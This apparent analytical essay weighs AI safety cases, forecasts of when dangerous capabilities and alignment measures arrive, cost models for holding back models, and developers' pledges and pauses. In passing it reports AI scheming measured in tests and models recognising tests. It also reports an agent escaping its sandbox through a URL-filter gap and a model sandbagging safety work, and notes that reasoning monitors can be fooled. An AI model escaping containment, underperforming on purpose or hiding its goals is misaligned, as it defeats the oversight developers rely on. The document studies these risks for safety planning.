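Feakins and colleagues mainly complain that AI researchers begin their safety cases too late. Much of the work they reviewed assesses whether a finished model is safe to release, and concludes that it is because testers found nothing wrong. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and test flights are only part of the evidence. An AI developer would likewise keep a log of hazards from the start and record what it did about each. If the hazard were that a model could help someone make weapons, the developer would note that it can't remove every dangerous document from the training data, train the model to refuse such requests, add further protections because that training is imperfect, and name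 someone to accept the remaining risk.

This would have helped with the Hugging Face breach, which happened before release, but it does less for alignment. As an example of risk reduction, Feakins and colleagues cite work in which OpenAI and Apollo Research cut the rate of scheming from over 10 percent to under 1 percent. Those rates were measured in tests, which models increasingly recognise, so a developer could record the result accurately in its log and still not know the risk in real use.

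The researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", distorting how developers reason, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. The Nimrod case shows that a large organisation can set out to do this and still produce a document that defends what the organisation already believes.

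*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, makes a broader comparison with older industries. The paper, part of a series published by MIRI, reviews five frameworks from December 2023 to March 2025, most of which the developers have since replaced. None stated how much residual risk the developer would accept, and none adequately allowed for tests that miss a dangerous ability. Google DeepMind, for example, described protections for models that "pose risks of severe harm", when it could only mean models it had *assessed* as posing them.

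They write that nuclear operators must understand a plant so well and build in so much redundancy that it can often recover from several unprecedented failures. The comparison describes the standard fairly but leaves out how the industry reached it. Companies were already running reactors in 1974, when regulators understood emergency cooling so poorly that they had to prescribe pessimistic assumptions. AI developers' understanding of their systems is closer to what regulators had then than to what they had by 1988.

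AI developers are in one way worse off than the engineers of 1974, who knew the basic physics and so could choose a decay-heat figure that was very probably too high. Nobody knows what number to raise by 20 percent to get a cautious estimate of whether a model will deceive its developers. Collman and colleagues want companies to publish probabilities anyway, even if these are guesses, so that outsiders can challenge them. Although the probabilities would not be measurements, publishing them would expose disagreements that vague wording now hides.

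### OpenAI's guidelines

In its September 2026 guidelines, OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubts it can make them as rigorous for AI as they are in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unprecedented complexity. The guidelines apply to training runs, so they partly address the complaint that AI safety cases begin at release.

The details, as reported by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, would meet several of Haddon-Cave's objections:

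- A member of another team writes a dissent that looks for holes in the case and gives an independent estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond.
- The case then goes to senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run.
- Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.
- If staff discover something that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, a plan for pausing all affected runs takes effect.
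- Auditors get enough access to check that the case is true.

OpenAI is still putting these measures into practice. The vetoes depend on the judgement of leaders who all work for the company whose training they would be stopping. Haddon-Cave wanted thorough independence in regulation and auditing, and people willing to ask awkward questions.

Whether OpenAI staff feel free to ask such questions is disputed. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to speak. Wang had helped to lead the company's work on safety cases. This is their side of an employment dispute, but written dissent is of little use if staff expect to suffer for it.

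### No failure history and a new system every few months

Older industries improved their safety cases largely by investigating disasters. A safety employee who left OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 argued that AI can't rely on this (Tuoi Tre News, *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*, 2026). A clean record is also weak evidence that a system is safe. Someone relying only on the absence of disasters would have to watch an unchanging system for about 300 years to be 95 percent confident that disasters happen less than once a century. The Nimrod's 30-year record misled people who had far more experience with their aircraft than anyone has with a new AI model.

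Smaller failures are much more common and can supply some of the missing history. Collman and colleagues describe how oil companies use near misses to find risks that nobody had formally recorded. AI developers have had many near misses, including models that broke out of test environments and safeguards that staff switched off by mistake. Under OpenAI's guidelines, the company would publish its findings after investigating a serious case of misaligned behaviour. Other developers could then check whether their own safety cases had missed the same hazard.

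The pace of change is harder to deal with. In October 2026, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* warned that progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk. A safety case that took as long as the Nimrod's would describe a model its developer had retired years earlier. Developers can reuse the parts that change slowly, such as the security of their computers, but they have to redo any argument based on what the model can do. A useful case would therefore state what would invalidate it, such as a given rise in test scores or a new tool that gives the model internet access. OpenAI's plan for pausing runs is a step in that direction.

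The method's first step is also harder to apply to general-purpose models. An engineer can list the conditions in which an aircraft will fly, but a chatbot's users may ask it for almost anything, and some want to misuse it. Long, a doctoral student in York's safety assurance community, argues that engineers who apply these methods to advanced AI almost immediately face unsolved scientific questions about how intelligent agents behave.

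In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) doubts that safety cases should decide how fast AI development goes. He argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgements with no principled basis, under heavy commercial pressure to approve, and companies could continue dangerous work with official approval. A rule that blocks only dangerous releases may also stop work too late, like a driver who first tests the brakes at the edge of a cliff. Westover would restrict the use of AI in AI research now and develop a science of risk assessment in the meantime.

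His objection about late braking applies less to OpenAI's guidelines, which cover training. His more serious objection is that if nobody can make a sound case for a dangerous model, a company that applied the burden of proof honestly would have to stop. The nuclear regulators of 1974 had another choice. They could prescribe assumptions harsh enough to cover what they did not know and still license a plant that passed under them. They relaxed those assumptions only after fourteen years of experiments. AI developers can do something similar for misuse by assuming that a model has the dangerous ability and testing whether its filters still prevent misuse, but they have no equivalent calculation for alignment, pessimistic or realistic.

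## Does it make sense to be pessimistic about both dates at once?

A developer that can't calculate when alignment will be ready can still assume that the dangerous capability will arrive early and adequate mitigations late. *What's the short timeline plan?* (Hobbhahn, 2025) outlines such a plan for an imaginary company. The company fully expects to build artificial general intelligence by 2027, and will follow the plan as long as doing so delays it by no more than three months.

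Hobbhahn, who works at Apollo Research but was giving a personal opinion, thought AI could plausibly replace a top researcher at an AI lab by 2027. Progress since GPT-2 had exceeded most people's expectations, and he saw no fundamental obstacle that more training and better tools would not overcome. The AI companies gave similar dates, as did former employees, who had less reason to exaggerate.

He made what he called conservative assumptions about safety research. He assumed there would be no major breakthrough in interpretability or in methods for supervising highly capable models, so developers would have only improved versions of their existing tools. He also assumed that governments would sign no major treaty and that no company would stop racing. He thought these assumptions were reasonable for two or three years, and his main aim was to prevent the worst outcomes.

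Given these assumptions, the plan's minimum aims were strong security for model weights and assurance that the first AI to greatly speed up safety research was not successfully scheming, or secretly working against its developers. For the second aim, Hobbhahn relied mostly on methods that already existed in some form, such as monitoring a model's written reasoning and restricting what it could do even if it was scheming. He gave basic research lower priority because it was too risky a bet on that schedule.

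The plan is less pessimistic than it looks, because 2027 was Hobbhahn's median estimate for when the capability would arrive. He told readers who expected it later to give dates like 2027 a chance of perhaps more than 10 percent and to prepare for them anyway. For those readers, the plan was pessimistic about both dates.

Choosing pessimistic assumptions one at a time can also produce an inconsistent combination. Hobbhahn's plan needed models with readable reasoning, but he noticed that a company unwilling to pause for more than three months might also refuse to pay extra for them. One commenter pointed out that because the plan assumed governments would not react in time, it left out any work that might make them react.

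### Should a plan aim at early arrival?

It can make sense to prepare for an early date even if you don't think it's the most likely one. Cotton-Barratt argued in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015) that extra work on a problem of unknown difficulty has diminishing returns. If AI comes soon, people will have done less safety work in total, so any additional work matters more. Only people working now can help with the early scenarios, while there will still be time to work on the later ones.

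He compared AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving 20 to 70 years away, using median estimates from a few colleagues. They estimated that AI was 0.22 times as likely to arrive in the early period as in the later one, that work done now would be 1.5 times as relevant to early AI, and that the later problem would eventually receive ten times as many resources. Multiplying these (0.22 × 1.5 × 10) makes work aimed at the early period about 3.3 times as valuable as work aimed at the later one.

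That calculation assumes that work done today doesn't attract more work in future. Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes that it does, and that both fields keep growing exponentially. In that model, work aimed at the later period is about one and a half times as valuable as work aimed at the earlier one. He built the two models to err in different directions, and concluded only tentatively that people should pay more attention to early arrival.

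*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, similarly compares scenarios in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. The first two dates both fall within Cotton-Barratt's early period, so his figures can't be used to choose between them. Forethought accepts that an AI takeover is more likely if automation comes early, and that fewer people will have worked on preventing it. But preventing a takeover does more good if the future that follows is a good one, and early automation makes it more likely that a handful of people will seize power.

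Its two authors estimated that the future would be worth 30 to 50 percent more if automation came in 2035 than in 2027, provided that AI did not take over. Cutting the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do as much good as cutting it by up to 1.5 points in the 2027 case. Forethought thinks that experienced researchers who can start immediately may well manage the larger cut, but funders probably can't, because new organisations take time to absorb money. The authors admit that they might have ranked the dates differently on another day.

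In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), the Oxford philosopher warns against choosing plans to avoid regret. A five-year project might lose 20 or even 50 percent of its expected value because AI could arrive before it finishes, but it would still be the better choice if it would otherwise do ten times as much good as a quick one. Ord wants different people to prepare for different dates, so that someone covers each one.

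Hobbhahn's plan is a reasonable part of such a portfolio. The replies are mainly objections to everyone adopting it, and concern where people should put their effort. A developer must also estimate how long it may have to hold back a dangerous model, which depends on the gap between the two dates.

### How long could the gap be?

In a hypothetical example, a developer measures both dates in months from today. The arrival of dangerous capabilities, C, has a mean of 24 months, and alignment readiness, M, has a mean of 30. Both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 12 months, so each has about a two-in-three chance of falling within a year of its mean.

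The gap, M − C, is how long the capability exists without adequate mitigations. Its mean is 6 months. A negative gap means the mitigations are ready first.

A cautious planner might use the 10th percentile of the capability's arrival, 8.6 months, and the 90th percentile of readiness, 45.4 months. The capability has a one in ten chance of arriving before the first date, and readiness has the same chance of coming after the second. The dates are 36.8 months apart, just over three years.

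But if the two dates are independent, they will rarely both turn out so badly. The standard deviation of the gap is √(12² + 12²), or about 17 months, and its 90th percentile is 27.7 months. The paired figure of 36.8 months is at about the 96.5th percentile, so the planner, who wanted to be 90 percent sure of covering the gap, has unintentionally added nine months. This effect, called compounded conservatism, also inflated estimates of risk at toxic-waste sites.

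The paired figure is more reasonable once the capability has arrived early. If it arrives after 8.6 months, then on the same assumptions there is a 96 percent chance that the mitigations are not ready, and a developer needs about 37 months to be 90 percent sure of covering the rest of the gap.

Hobbhahn's pessimism about safety research is partly of this kind. Over two or three years, the most likely outcome may be that no breakthrough happens. Assuming that alignment won't be ready by an early arrival date for dangerous capabilities is much weaker than assuming that readiness will come at the 90th percentile of its own range.

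### When one date moves, does the other?

The dates may not be independent. Their correlation, r, ranges from +1, when they always move in the same direction, to −1, when they always move in opposite directions. In the example, the standard deviation of the gap is 12 × √(2 − 2r).

| Correlation | Standard deviation of the gap | 90th percentile of the gap | Chance that the gap exceeds 36.8 months |
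|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 12.0 months | 21.4 months | 0.5% |
| 0 | 17.0 months | 27.7 months | 3.5% |
| −0.5 | 20.8 months | 32.6 months | 7% |
| −1 | 24.0 months | 36.8 months | 10% |

The gap between the two pessimistic dates is the true 90th percentile of the gap only if the dates have a correlation of −1, so that for every month the capability comes early, readiness comes a month late.

The two dates would have a correlation of +0.5 if half of the variance in each came from something that moved both the same way, and the rest was unrelated. The obvious candidate is the general pace of AI research, since AI systems that speed up capability research can speed up safety research too. The kind of AI also affects both dates. Forethought suggests that today's models may be unusually easy to make safe because they learn about human values from human text. A dangerous capability that arrives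 soon will probably come from such models. One that arrives much later may come from a new kind of system, for which researchers might have to redo much of their alignment work.

Competition lowers the correlation between the two dates. A developer that learns a rival is close may move researchers and computing power from safety to capabilities, which makes dangerous capabilities arrive sooner and delays alignment readiness. If each date moved by 8 months, the average gap would grow from 6 months to 22. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) presents a model in which capability research, safety research and paying customers all draw on the same limited supply of chips. In that model, shifting chips from safety to capabilities has the same effect even without a rival.

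Even if the two dates are positively correlated, the gap between them can be long. Ord thinks AI may speed up capability research more than alignment or governance, and OpenAI's finding that one model quietly did worse work on some safety tasks lends this some support. If AI brought arrival forward by 10 months and readiness by only 4, both dates would move earlier, but a 6-month gap would grow to 12 months.

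The two dates are correlated only if learning that the capability will come late changes the expected date of readiness. If the capability comes a year later than expected, researchers get another year to prepare, which shortens the gap by a year. Subtracting the capability date from the readiness date already accounts for that extra year, so it isn't a correlation.

Nobody has measured the correlation between the two dates, and it probably differs between mitigations. Anthropic's roadmap is weak evidence that faster AI progress speeds up checkable engineering more than alignment research, since Anthropic finished its work on automated attacks early but retired its alignment goal. If so, the correlation for alignment may be close to zero or, under heavy competition, negative.

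### How long should a planned hold last?

Even if the developer knew the correlation, it would still have to choose a percentile. Whether 90 percent is the right level of confidence depends on how bad it is to be wrong in each direction, not on the dates themselves.

Suppose the developer plans to hold the model back for H months after the capability arrives. If the hold is too short, a dangerous model is in use without adequate mitigations, which does harm L for each missing month. If it is too long, people go without a model that would have been safe, which does harm D for each extra month.

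The developer can decide one month at a time. With a planned hold of 20 months and independent dates, there is about a 20 percent chance that the gap is longer than the hold. If L is 99 and D is 1, adding a month saves about 20 (0.2 × 99) on average and wastes about 0.8, so the developer should add the month and then consider the next one.

It should stop when the expected saving has fallen to the expected waste. If F is the chance that the gap is no longer than H, the two are equal when L × (1 − F) = D × F, which gives F = L/(L + D). The best hold is therefore the L/(L + D) quantile of the gap. This is called the newsvendor problem because shopkeepers face it when they order newspapers without knowing how many they will sell.

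If underestimating the gap is as bad as overestimating it, the developer should plan for the median gap of 6 months. If underestimating is 9 times as bad, the developer should plan for the 90th percentile, 27.7 months. If it is 99 times as bad, the developer should plan for the 99th percentile, 45.5 months, which is almost nine months longer than the paired figure.

The next table compares four plans by their average loss, measured in months of needless delay. At a ratio of 99 to 1, a month of exposure to a dangerous model counts as 99 months of needless delay.

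| Plan | Planned hold | Chance that it is too short | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap | 6.0 months | 50% | 673 |
| 90th percentile of the gap | 27.7 months | 10% | 98 |
| 10th percentile of arrival with 90th of readiness | 36.8 months | 3.5% | 50 |
| 99th percentile of the gap | 45.5 months | 1% | 41 |

Planning for the average is by far the worst choice, with about sixteen times the loss of the best plan. The paired figure's loss is about a fifth higher than the best plan's. If the true ratio is only 9 to 1, the paired figure is too long but still does fairly well, with a loss about an eighth higher than the best plan's. At 999 to 1, its loss would be about five times the best plan's.

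The paired figure is therefore a tolerable rule of thumb over a fairly wide range. But anyone who adopts it is also assuming, probably without realising it, how much worse a month of exposure is than a month of needless delay. With independent dates, a 36.8-month hold is best only if exposure is about 28 times as bad. At a correlation of +0.5 the implied ratio is about 190 to 1, and at −0.5 it is about 13 to 1. For a planner who thinks the ratio is 99 to 1, 36.8 months is slightly too long at +0.5, where the best hold is 33.9 months, and much too short at −0.5, where the best hold is 54.4 months.

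The implied ratio also depends on how many parts the planner divides the problem into. Suppose the gap depends on four independent quantities with equal spreads, perhaps because the planner estimates the elicitation gap and the evaluation lag separately. Taking the 90th percentile of each gives the 99.5th percentile of the total, and an implied ratio of about 190 to 1. With three quantities the ratio is about 75 to 1, and with one it is 9 to 1. The number of quantities the planner estimates separately doesn't affect how harmful a dangerous model would be, so it shouldn't determine how cautious the plan is.

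It is better to estimate each date honestly, including its uncertainty and how the two dates are related, and to state separately how much worse it is to err in one direction than in the other. British safety law does something similar with its test of gross disproportion.

The developer should also revise the plan as it learns more. If the capability arrives after 8.6 months, the best hold at 99 to 1 grows from 45.5 months to a little over 49. If alignment research then succeeds sooner than expected, the developer can end the hold. A promise to wait until the mitigations work adjusts the length of the hold automatically, which is a strong argument for such promises. But before making one, the developer still needs to estimate how long the hold will last, so that it can decide whether it can wait that long. It also needs a way to recognise readiness, which alignment researchers don't yet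 have.

### Long tails

The bell curve makes extreme delays very unlikely, but real forecasts are often much wider and more lopsided. For example, Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038, but the range he considers 80 percent likely runs from about three years to more than a hundred years away.

For a developer planning a hold, the tail of the readiness forecast is the more worrying one. The capability may already have arrived unnoticed, but not much before today, whereas alignment could take decades or never be ready. At 99 to 1, if there is more than a 1 percent chance that alignment will never be ready, the rule always favors waiting another month, however long the developer has already waited.

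Not knowing the shape of the distribution matters most when the stakes are very uneven. In 1958 Scarf worked out what to do when only the mean and standard deviation are known. He chose the quantity with the best result under whichever distribution is worst for that choice. If the mean is m, the standard deviation is s, and q is L/(L + D), the answer is

H = m + (s/2) × (2q − 1)/√(q(1 − q)).

With independent dates, Scarf's formula gives 28.6 months at 9 to 1, less than a month longer than the bell curve does. At 99 to 1 it gives about 90 months, almost twice the bell curve's figure. The worst-case distribution at 99 to 1 has a 99 percent chance of a gap of about 4 months and a 1 percent chance of one of about fourteen and a half years. It has the same mean and standard deviation as the bell curve, so a developer that had estimated only those two numbers could not tell the two distributions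 apart.

Critics find such two-point distributions unrealistic. Das, Dhara and Natarajan (2018), in *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor*, reply that the quantity the method recommends is what matters. They show that Scarf's answer is also the best for a smoother distribution with a very heavy tail, in which extreme values are rare but not negligible. In numerical tests at high cost ratios, where they mixed a small amount of a heavy-tailed distribution into an ordinary one, Scarf-type answers did better than answers based on the ordinary distribution alone.

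This means that at high cost ratios the answer depends mostly on the part of the distribution people know least about, not that a developer should plan for 90 months. The example's 45.5 months shows that the paired figure can be too short, but it is not a recommendation for a real company.

### Catastrophe and competition

The rule also treats each month of exposure as equally bad, which is roughly right if the monthly chance of catastrophe is small. Gan calculates that at 1 percent a month, a year of exposure carries a risk of about 11 percent, nearly twelve times the risk of one month.

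If the risk is 10 percent a month, a year of exposure carries a risk of about 70 percent. Cutting exposure from twelve months to eleven lowers the risk by only about 3 percentage points, while cutting it from one month to zero lowers the risk by 9.5. When catastrophe is both likely and irreversible, a developer gains little from lengthening a hold that will still be far too short.

Waiting too long is also easier to correct than releasing too early. A developer that discovers it has waited too long can release the model the next day, but nobody can undo a catastrophe caused by an early release. This favours starting with a long hold and reviewing it often.

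A hold doesn't remove all the danger, however. Gan distinguishes the risk of building a stronger model from the risk of having the current one. A pause in development stops only the first, because staff may keep using the existing model and thieves may steal it. If half the danger continued throughout the hold, each extra month would prevent only half as much harm. A ratio of 99 to 1 would become 49.5 to 1, and the best hold would shorten from 45.5 months to about 41.

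The harm from delay also varies, and may rise sharply when a less careful rival is about to take the lead. Gan represents this as a deadline, with each stage of development at most 12 months late. In the example, a 12-month hold would cover the gap 64 percent of the time, and a three-month hold, which Hobbhahn's imaginary company would accept, would cover it 43 percent of the time.

Under the cost rule, a three-month hold is best only if a month of exposure is about three-quarters as bad as a month of needless delay. Few companies would defend that ratio in public. A company might reply that it set the limit because of a rival's progress, not its own view of the harm. It should then say how much worse it expects the rival to be, because its limit depends on that estimate.

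Gan also shows that a regulator may be unable to guarantee both a limit on danger and a limit on delay. In an example based on the AI Futures Project's judgements, safety researchers have to make the final model 57 times less hazardous, and the company has 30 months to finish development. The researchers would need at least 17 months even with all the company's computing power. If safety research is only half as productive as expected, the same work takes about 34 months, and the company must break one of the limits. The regulator has to set both limits before anyone knows how productive the research will be.

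### Estimates from people with something to lose

All these calculations depend on honest estimates, but the developer that supplies them usually benefits from a short hold. People under the kind of pressure that Karnofsky described at Anthropic can bias the estimates without lying, by settling each doubtful question in the developer's favor.

Suppose a developer estimates arrival 6 months too late and readiness 6 months too early, then follows the 99 to 1 rule exactly and plans a hold of 33.5 months. On the correct estimates, that hold has about a 5 percent chance of being too short instead of 1 percent, so the developer is acting as though the ratio were 18 to 1.

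Overconfidence can do more damage. If the developer gets both means right but believes each standard deviation is 6 months when it is 12, it will plan a hold of 25.7 months. That hold has a 12 percent chance of being too short, which corresponds to a ratio of about 7 to 1. Outsiders are also less likely to notice this error, because both central dates look reasonable.

The strongest argument for cautious defaults is that a company's interests can bias its estimates. A regulator that can't check the company's probabilities may do better to prescribe a pessimistic assumption, as nuclear regulators did in 1974. The company could replace that assumption only with evidence that outsiders had examined.

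But the default has to come from outside the company. Requiring a developer to combine the 10th percentile of arrival with the 90th percentile of readiness would not be enough, because the developer would take both percentiles from its own forecasts. If it forecast arrival 6 months later and readiness 6 months earlier, the paired figure would fall from 36.8 months to 24.8. That is less than the 27.7 months that an honest forecaster would need in order to be 90 percent sure of covering the gap, yet the developer could still describe both inputs as cautious.

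## What does erring in each direction cost?

Applying the cost rule in the previous section requires estimates of the harm from a month of exposure to a dangerous model and the loss from a month of needless delay. Nobody has measured either across the industry, but developers have published enough about their filters, monitors and pauses for rough estimates of parts of both.

### What the biology filters cost

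A filter that turns out to be unnecessary still uses computing power on every exchange it checks and refuses some harmless requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) measured both effects for the first version of Anthropic's classifiers. On 5,000 randomly chosen conversations from Claude.ai, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They added 23.7 percent to the computing power needed to run the model.

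*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a replacement that needs much less computing. A very simple detector checks every exchange as the model writes, and a second classifier, built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, checks more closely. The system refuses 0.05 percent of users' queries, and its computing overhead is 3.5 percent of its predecessor's. If that predecessor had the same overhead as the first version, the new overhead is about 0.8 percent. Protection does not seem to have weakened, since testers found no single jailbreak that drew even half-detailed answers to all eight of their target questions. The two refusal rates aren't directly comparable, because the earlier one counts extra refusals per conversation and the new one counts all refusals per query, including justified ones.

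By a rough calculation, the lower price could make the filters worth their cost. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert thought that certain new AI abilities would raise the yearly risk of an epidemic killing 100,000 people from 0.3 to 1.5 percent. That increase amounts to an expected 1,200 deaths a year. If preventing a death is worth $3 million, filters that removed all the added risk would be worth $3.6 billion a year. If developers together spend $50 billion a year running their models, the first version's overhead would cost them nearly $12 billion a year, and the current version's about $400 million.

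On these numbers, the first version costs more than it is worth, unless the law multiplies the benefit by ten, as in the oil-platform example. The current version is worth running if the chance that models have the dangerous abilities is above about one in nine. The inputs are guesses, and no filter removes all the risk. But the filters became nearly thirty times cheaper in a year, and that could outweigh a large disagreement about how dangerous the models are.

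### Who gets refused

An average refusal rate doesn't show which users are refused most. If one query in 1,000 comes from a biologist and every refusal falls on a biologist, a refusal rate of one in 2,000 means the filter blocks half of all biologists' queries. The real pattern is surely less extreme, but a filter against biological weapons is most likely to obstruct people whose work resembles weapons research, including some vaccine developers.

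Developers can reduce the harm from needless restrictions through trusted-access schemes, in which they check who users are and let approved users do work that is blocked for others. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Action Plan* argues for giving trusted defenders such access because advanced hacking abilities are unlikely to stay inside a few American companies for long. By that argument, a needless restriction in cybersecurity also adds to the danger, because defenders lose time they could have spent finding and repairing flaws.

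The schemes are less useful if a developer closes them in an emergency. According to SentiSense's *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns*, a news aggregator's summary, researchers reported that OpenAI had withdrawn their access under its Trusted Access for Cyber programme as it tightened security. If so, they lost access when defenders most needed it. Each exemption also creates a gap where a fault can go unnoticed, as happened with the contractors at Anthropic. A developer can limit that danger by logging what exempt users do even if it doesn't block them.

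### What monitoring and pauses cost

OpenAI says its new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power used to run the monitored models. The increase in the company's total computing power is smaller. If those models used 30 percent of the total, monitoring would add 6 percent to it. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company does not intend to bill customers for the monitoring.

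An individual false alarm does much less harm. When the system raises its most serious kind of alert, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that the monitors are limited because they rely partly on a model's written reasoning, which does not always reflect its real goals. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had designed its training to make models less likely to conceal their goals in this way.

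Stopping training costs more. In August 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure.

The second pause followed an incident on 20 September. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) describes an agent that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web but reached a public chatbot through a gap it found in the filter that handles internet addresses. OpenAI stopped the run, and then all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. Work resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

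Both pauses responded to real problems, since OpenAI later confirmed Astra's Critical rating and the gap in the filter was real. But a pause delays development by the same amount whether or not the danger is real, so these two give a rough idea of how far a false alarm would set a developer back. They lasted 25 days in all. If a capability doubles every four months, a developer that makes no progress for 25 days ends up about 13 percent below where it would have been. OpenAI's loss was probably smaller because some of its work continued.

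Pauses can also delay readiness. If a pause stops safety and capability research equally, it delays both dates and leaves the gap between them unchanged. OpenAI tried to avoid this by moving its safety and alignment work to the newly secured systems first.

### What late alarms cost

Much of the disruption to OpenAI's work in August resulted from acting late. After the Hugging Face breach, it stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then reviewed each piece of work separately to decide whether it could resume. A significant number were still paused on 18 August. If OpenAI had built the stronger isolation beforehand, it could have moved the work there on a schedule. Leaving the model that escaped unmonitored had saved perhaps a fifth of that model's running costs. Attributing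 the whole disruption to caution would overstate the burden of acting early.

The harm to other people was limited in that case. In biology, the experts' estimates imply about 100 expected deaths for each month that models have the dangerous abilities and nobody filters them. This figure is as uncertain as the estimates behind it, and almost all of it comes from a small chance of a very large disaster.

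How long the harm lasts depends on how the developer released the model. A company that runs a model on its own computers can add a filter or withdraw access on the day it discovers its mistake, but a company that has published the weights can't recall them. Suppose an unprotected model creates a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each month. If the company discovers the problem and withdraws the model after four months, the total risk is about 4 percent. If it has published the weights and society needs five years to build defences, the risk is about 45 percent.

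Publishing a model's weights justifies a wider safety margin than hosting the model does, because publication can't be reversed. It also has large benefits, including for researchers whom no trusted-access scheme has approved. Poor security justifies a wider margin too, because the theft of weights is just as irreversible.

### Do repeated alarms lose their force?

Since most precautions against small chances of danger prove unnecessary, outsiders may stop trusting a company that often takes them. Some loss of trust is reasonable. Suppose an outsider thinks it equally likely that each precaution has a one in ten chance of being necessary or that the company's precautions are never necessary. After ten unnecessary precautions, the outsider should still give the first possibility about a 26 percent chance. An outsider who took each precaution as a firm claim that the model was dangerous would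 lose trust after the first unnecessary one.

People who raise an alarm can protect their credibility by saying how likely the danger is. After a year without incident, "We think there is a one in ten chance" remains more credible than "this model is dangerous." Precautions that impose little burden also help, because people have less reason to resent them.

Developers' warnings also raise doubts about their motives. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, covered OpenAI's talk of slowing down alongside its decision to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because it was short of computing power. A reader could wonder how much of the restraint was about safety. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, acknowledges that Anthropic's warnings get it accused of hype and of trying to shape regulation in its own favour. A company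 can't answer that charge by issuing more warnings, but confirmation from someone who doesn't stand to profit would help.

### Should a company keep a pledge it expects to break?

False alarms do a company more harm under a strict pledge, so it may abandon the pledge just before it would have to comply. Williams and Freund think Anthropic had three options in February 2026. It could keep its pledge and stop when its safeguards were not ready, but by its own account it would then lose the ability to do safety research. It could keep the pledge and use the exception that applied when competitors were careless, but this would give it a reason to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the pledge, explain why, and publish more about its risks and plans.

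They prefer the third because they think it is better to be honest about constraints than to leave in place commitments the company won't follow. Their first reaction was rather negative, but they became less worried, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

They also set out the objections fairly. A company that reports an unacceptable risk and carries on will not provoke the scrutiny, and perhaps regulation, that it can expect if it breaks a public pledge. A real pause would have shown that Anthropic believed its own warnings, and might have moved governments to act. Many people who had thought the pledge binding now trust Anthropic less. Other developers that copied its framework may weaken their own promises without adding reports like Anthropic's. And if competition is the problem, Anthropic should have been campaigning harder for regulation. Amodei's proposals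 for legislation, nine months later, partly meet that last objection.

The defence is sound but incomplete. A pledge that nobody means to keep gives false assurance, and it gives staff a reason to deny that a threshold has been crossed. But Anthropic could have been honest about what it could not promise and still promised more. Williams and Freund suggest commitments it could have kept whatever its competitors did, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals, or board approval before releasing models above a certain level of ability. Commitments like these burden a company little if the alarm is false, so it has less reason to drop them.

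### Does a pause help less careful rivals?

Anthropic dropped its pledge, arguing that a developer that pauses alone lets less careful ones take the lead. OpenAI's pause in August was a small test of this argument. Anthropic said it had no need to slow down, although it also reported stopping its higher-risk training environments that month. Axios' headline, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), shows how a pause can look like a defeat. Even so, OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September.

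Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic led one Chinese rival in hacking ability by four to seven months. A complete stop of 25 days would use up between an eighth and a fifth of that lead. The competition argument is therefore weak against pauses of a few weeks but much stronger against pauses of years, which the highest security standards might require.

The downside of pausing also depends on who would take the lead. Amodei objects to stopping because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But Anthropic's closest competitor is OpenAI, and the leaders of both companies say they want to slow down. Gizmodo's *OpenAI joins Anthropic in call for international AI watchdog* reports Anthropic's view that slowing AI development worldwide "would likely be a good thing" if it were possible. Siddiqui reports that in September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed a voluntary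 pause coordinated with rivals, though agreement might be hard to reach. If each company would slow down but fears that the other won't, most of the downside of pausing comes from the lack of an agreement.

A careful company can also influence its competitors. Amodei writes that when recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few do, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This gives a leading developer a reason to be the first to adopt measures that others can realistically copy. He admits that staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

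### Can delay make later progress more abrupt?

Another objection is that chips keep accumulating during a pause, a build-up called a compute overhang. When training resumes, developers can use all of them at once, and models may improve so suddenly that safety work falls behind. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a 2023 LessWrong essay, reconstructs this argument from Altman's public statements. Its two writers had no contact with OpenAI's leaders and did not fully accept the argument.

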